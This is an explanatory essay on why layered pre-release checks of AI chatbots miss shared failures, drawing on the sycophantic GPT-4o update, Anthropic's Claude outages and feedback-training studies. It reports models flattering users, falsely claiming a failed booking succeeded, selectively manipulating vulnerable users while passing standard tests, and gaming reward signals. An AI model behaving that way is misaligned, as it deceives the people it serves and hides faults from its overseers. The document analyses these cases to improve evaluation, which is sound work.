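Suppose the online shop has three checks, and each misses 20% of bad releases. If the misses are independent, eight in every 1,000 bad releases would get past all three and reach customers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%).

Now suppose half of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. The blind spot covers 10% of bad releases, and these always get through. Each check also misses one in nine of the remaining 90%, which brings its total back to 20%. The share that gets past all three is:

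0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

About 101 of the 1,000 bad releases would now reach customers. A fourth check with the same blind spot would stop only one more. A much weaker check that misses half of all bad releases, including half of those in the blind spot, would cut the number to about 50.

Different checks can easily share a blind spot. If the shop uses one language model to write its test cases, play the customer and judge the replies, a mistake that the model doesn't recognise could pass all three stages. A false refund promise could likewise pass any number of checks that cover only the messages.

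The shop can use its records to estimate how often its checks miss the same failures. If its test suite and its judge each missed ten of 50 past failures, about two would be expected to get past both by chance. If six did, the two checks probably share a weakness. The records make the checks look better than they are, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed. The shop can partly correct for this by planting faults, such as running a deliberately flattering version of the assistant through all its checks.

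### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then its flagship model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check showed before the release. The offline evals generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers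 working on related subjects such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the version because of the good eval and A/B results, despite the testers' vague unease.

The release reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend while users complained publicly, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

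The evidence before the release was less contradictory than it looked. The offline tests didn't measure flattery, so good scores on them weren't evidence that the model didn't flatter. The A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. A model could therefore do well in this test because it flattered users, much as the Bing bug raised revenue by making search results worse. Only the testers could have noticed the problem, and some partly did.

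The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training, so the A/B test partly measured something the model had learned to produce. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has 70% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. At 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

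OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, so the problem may have come from combining them.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reports AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a request and rates the answer. This is a good reason for the shop to keep its outside raters, who gain nothing when the assistant gives in to a customer's argument for a late refund.

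After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B test looked good. The company also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### What models learn from users' approval

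*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described the danger before OpenAI's update. The researchers trained small models on feedback from simulated users. In one set of tasks, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and after training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. The shop's assistant did almost exactly the same thing with the kettle refund. The customer thanked it, so training on customers' reactions would have rewarded the false promise.

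In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

The researchers used an LLM judge to remove bad conversations from the training data. In the booking tasks, this stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge didn't catch. The users were simulated and the researchers chose tasks where they expected trouble, so the study shows that training on approval can produce these behaviors but doesn't measure how often it does so in real products.

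Later evidence from real users is similar but milder. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked on Meta's chatbot, whose users can respond to a message with a heart, called a Love Reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. Before training on the hearts, the researchers tested them as a proxy metric, with good results. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A model that predicted hearts also forecast the live results of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95.

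They then trained two new versions, one with a small weight on predicted hearts and one with a larger weight, and compared them with a baseline in an A/B test:

| Version | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 0.7% |
| Small weight | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Larger weight | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from an offline model trained on annotators' preferences. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the version that gave hearts more weight learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. A team that looked only at the A/B test would have chosen this version because it increased hearts by 28%, but hearts are so rare that this amounts to 28 more per 100,000 replies.

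The forecasts were probably so good because the ten earlier versions had not been trained to get hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

Researchers have since tried to explain or control the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed, and analyses mathematically how training on human preferences can increase it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction, so developers can identify and penalise any that improves suspiciously. This should make tricks such as the early goodbyes easier to diagnose, but all the signals still come from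 users, who may not know that an answer is wrong.

### Three bugs in the servers

A product can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes how three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of their answers in August and early September 2025.

The first bug began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made these errors much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

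The other two bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. A workaround had hidden this second bug since December 2024, and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests did not reveal the problems users were reporting. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can succeed despite an error. The bug's effect on an average score would also have been small for most of August. If one misrouted request in four failed, the overall pass rate would have dropped by 0.2 points at first and by 4 points at the bug's peak. A 0.2-point drop is far too small for a suite like the shop's to detect, and a 4-point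 drop is borderline.

Individual users could have a much worse experience even while the average barely changed. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that happened, the system tended to send the same user's later messages there too. Someone whose whole session was misrouted had good reason to say that Claude had become much worse.

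Reading the affected conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can look at them, especially if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's change to the traffic.

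User complaints exposed the problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the complaints had been building mainly since late August and ranged from general grumbling to detailed bug reports. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), says that community reports helped to isolate the bugs. Anthropic fixed the routing error on September 4, 30 days after it began, and closed the incident on September 17.

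Anthropic then developed evals that distinguish better between working and broken versions of its systems, and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. An offline suite that runs on separate, healthy servers can't detect a routing error, no matter how many test cases it includes. The company also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

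Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticized Anthropic for relying on more evals when it seemed to lack ordinary software tests. His criticism is fair for two of the bugs, because code can check which server handled a request or whether an English answer contains Thai characters. Anthropic did add a test for unexpected characters. The third bug would have been harder to catch because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

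### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again complained for weeks that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. The model had not changed, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In use | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, but much faster |
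| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | No problem |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | No problem in several weeks of testing |

Internal evals detected a small loss of quality from the first of the three changes, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that internal evals and staff use caught none of them. Anthropic decided the extra speed was worth the loss, and users disagreed. The company tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so it eventually reversed the change. A better test would not have prevented this mistake, because the question was how much quality users would give up for speed.

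The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper and quicker to resume. But the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users, and it made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

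The bug had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and few tests are likely to wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how the system queued messages. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

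The third change told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. It passed the evals Anthropic had chosen. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error, and when a team runs many evals, some scores will fall by chance. But the drop appeared with both models, and withdrawing a single instruction had little downside, so Anthropic was right not to wait for more proof.

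Users again noticed the problems first. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic published its full explanation on April 23, seven weeks after the first change.

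The company has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version customers have, to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to release more gradually any change that might reduce quality. It also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The result is only modest evidence that the reviewer would have prevented the incident, because finding a bug in code already known to be faulty is easier than finding it among thousands of harmless changes.

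### When a warning should stop a release

OpenAI gave two favourable results more weight than its testers' unease. Layered checks give much less protection when favourable results can override a warning like this. Suppose again that three independent checks each miss 20% of bad releases. If any one check can stop a release, 0.8% of bad releases get through. If at least two must fail it, 10.4% get through, about as many as with the shared blind spot.

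But giving every check a veto stops more good releases. If each check wrongly fails 5% of good releases, a majority vote blocks 0.7% of them and a veto blocks 14%. The shop can block fewer good releases by treating a tester's warning as a reason to pause and investigate, not as a final decision.

Suppose the shop prepares 50 releases a year, and two of them have a serious fault that its automated checks can't detect. Testers sense something wrong in 80% of such releases, but also in 15% of the other 48, so they give about nine warnings a year, seven of them false. If the shop cancelled a release after every warning, it would lose four or five good releases for each bad one it stopped. If it instead delayed the release by two days, false alarms would add about 14 days of delay a year, or nine days for each bad release stopped. That delay is worthwhile if the fault might be an assistant that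 misleads customers about money, but not if the testers merely dislike its greeting.

The shop could also ask two testers to work separately and pause only if both object. If their errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from seven a year to about one, but it would catch only 64% of bad releases instead of 80%.

These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. OpenAI described one warning that turned out to be right, but not how often its testers had felt uneasy about versions that caused no trouble. Lambert notes that slightly strange models are common and that testers can struggle to identify what bothers them, so false alarms may be frequent. The shop should record every warning and its outcome so that, after a year or two, it would know how much weight to give its testers' doubts.

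During the pause, the shop should first establish whether the checks with good results could have detected the suspected problem. If they could, and they have enough data, their results count against the warning. If they couldn't, the tester's judgement is the only relevant evidence so far, and the shop should next try to measure the problem. For example, if a tester feels that the assistant has become too agreeable, the shop could write 100 requests in which a customer confidently misstates the returns policy and run them on both versions. If the old version goes along with the customer in five cases and the new one in 20, the shop has a clear reason to block the release and a new set of regression tests.

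If the results are about the same and the tester is still uneasy, the shop can release the new version to 1% of customers and have people read a sample of those conversations, as long as any harm would be easy to reverse. The shop can apologise for an odd tone and restore the old version within hours, but it can't easily recover money it has paid to the wrong people. If the suspected fault could cause harm that is hard to reverse, the release should wait until somebody has explained what the tester saw.

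Disagreement between two automated scores can also be useful. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a new version of Meta's entertainment chatbots that was tested with a model trained to predict people's preferences. On users' conversations, the model rated the new version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, when 50% to 65% was typical. On conversations from inside the company, the figure was only 43.7%. Meta released the new version in an A/B test anyway, and active users' engagement with the chatbots fell by 2.9%.

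This probably happened because training had exploited weaknesses in the scoring model that were specific to one kind of conversation. Meta now treats a large gap between the two scores, or any score above 65%, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did better. An unusually high score is as much a reason for suspicion as an unusually low one, though the exact limit may not suit other products because it rests mainly on one failure.

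### Complaints as a last defence

When every check before a release misses the same problem, users may be the only ones left to notice it. Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's view that when data and anecdotes conflict, the anecdotes are usually right, because the data measure the wrong thing. The three incidents fit this view well, but people seldom write postmortems about complaints that turned out to be unfounded.

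In August 2024, for instance, users complained that Claude had become less helpful. Willison quotes Anthropic's reply that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem, and that the company had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it. The investigation's result is weak evidence that Claude had not become worse, since Anthropic's first checks also found nothing in 2026. The statement that nothing had changed is stronger evidence. People may think less of an unchanged product because they have started giving it harder tasks or have read other people's complaints.

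Small problems are also easy to miss among the usual complaints. Suppose the shop gets about 200 complaints a week about its assistant, give or take 28 by chance, and one in 50 affected customers complains. A bug that spoils 0.8% of the week's 100,000 conversations adds 16 complaints, which nobody will notice, while a bug that spoils 16% adds 320. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests in early August and 16% at its peak, which may be why the complaints only became conspicuous at the end of the month.

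Like other live measurements, complaints can reveal a problem much earlier when they are broken down by group. So for each complaint, the shop should record the version, the server and the length of any break in the conversation. It should also keep a single list of every recent change, including server changes that aren't supposed to affect quality.

Detailed evidence is much more useful than a general impression. InfoQ describes an audit by a Claude Code user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with more than 234,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and do less research first, which broadly matched the causes that Anthropic later identified. Other figures from outside the company are harder to interpret. Nolan cites a security firm's estimate that Claude's code quality had fallen by 47%. He also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which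 Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. The Veracode tests compare different models and show hardly any difference, so they don't support the claim of a sudden decline.

Anthropic credits users who sent reports through the product or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. A report button can also ease the privacy problem of 2025 if it includes a request for permission to read the conversation. When customers complain and the shop's tests find nothing, support staff should say that the shop hasn't yet reproduced the problem and ask for an example, instead of assuring customers that the assistant is working normally.

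Some serious failures produce few complaints. Sometimes this is because users like the behavior, as many did with the flattering GPT-4o, at least in the small A/B test. In other cases, nobody is watching. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working directly with an agent, but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. If the shop's assistant starts writing faulty notes that only the warehouse software reads, customers will complain about late parcels, and it may take weeks for anyone to suspect the assistant.
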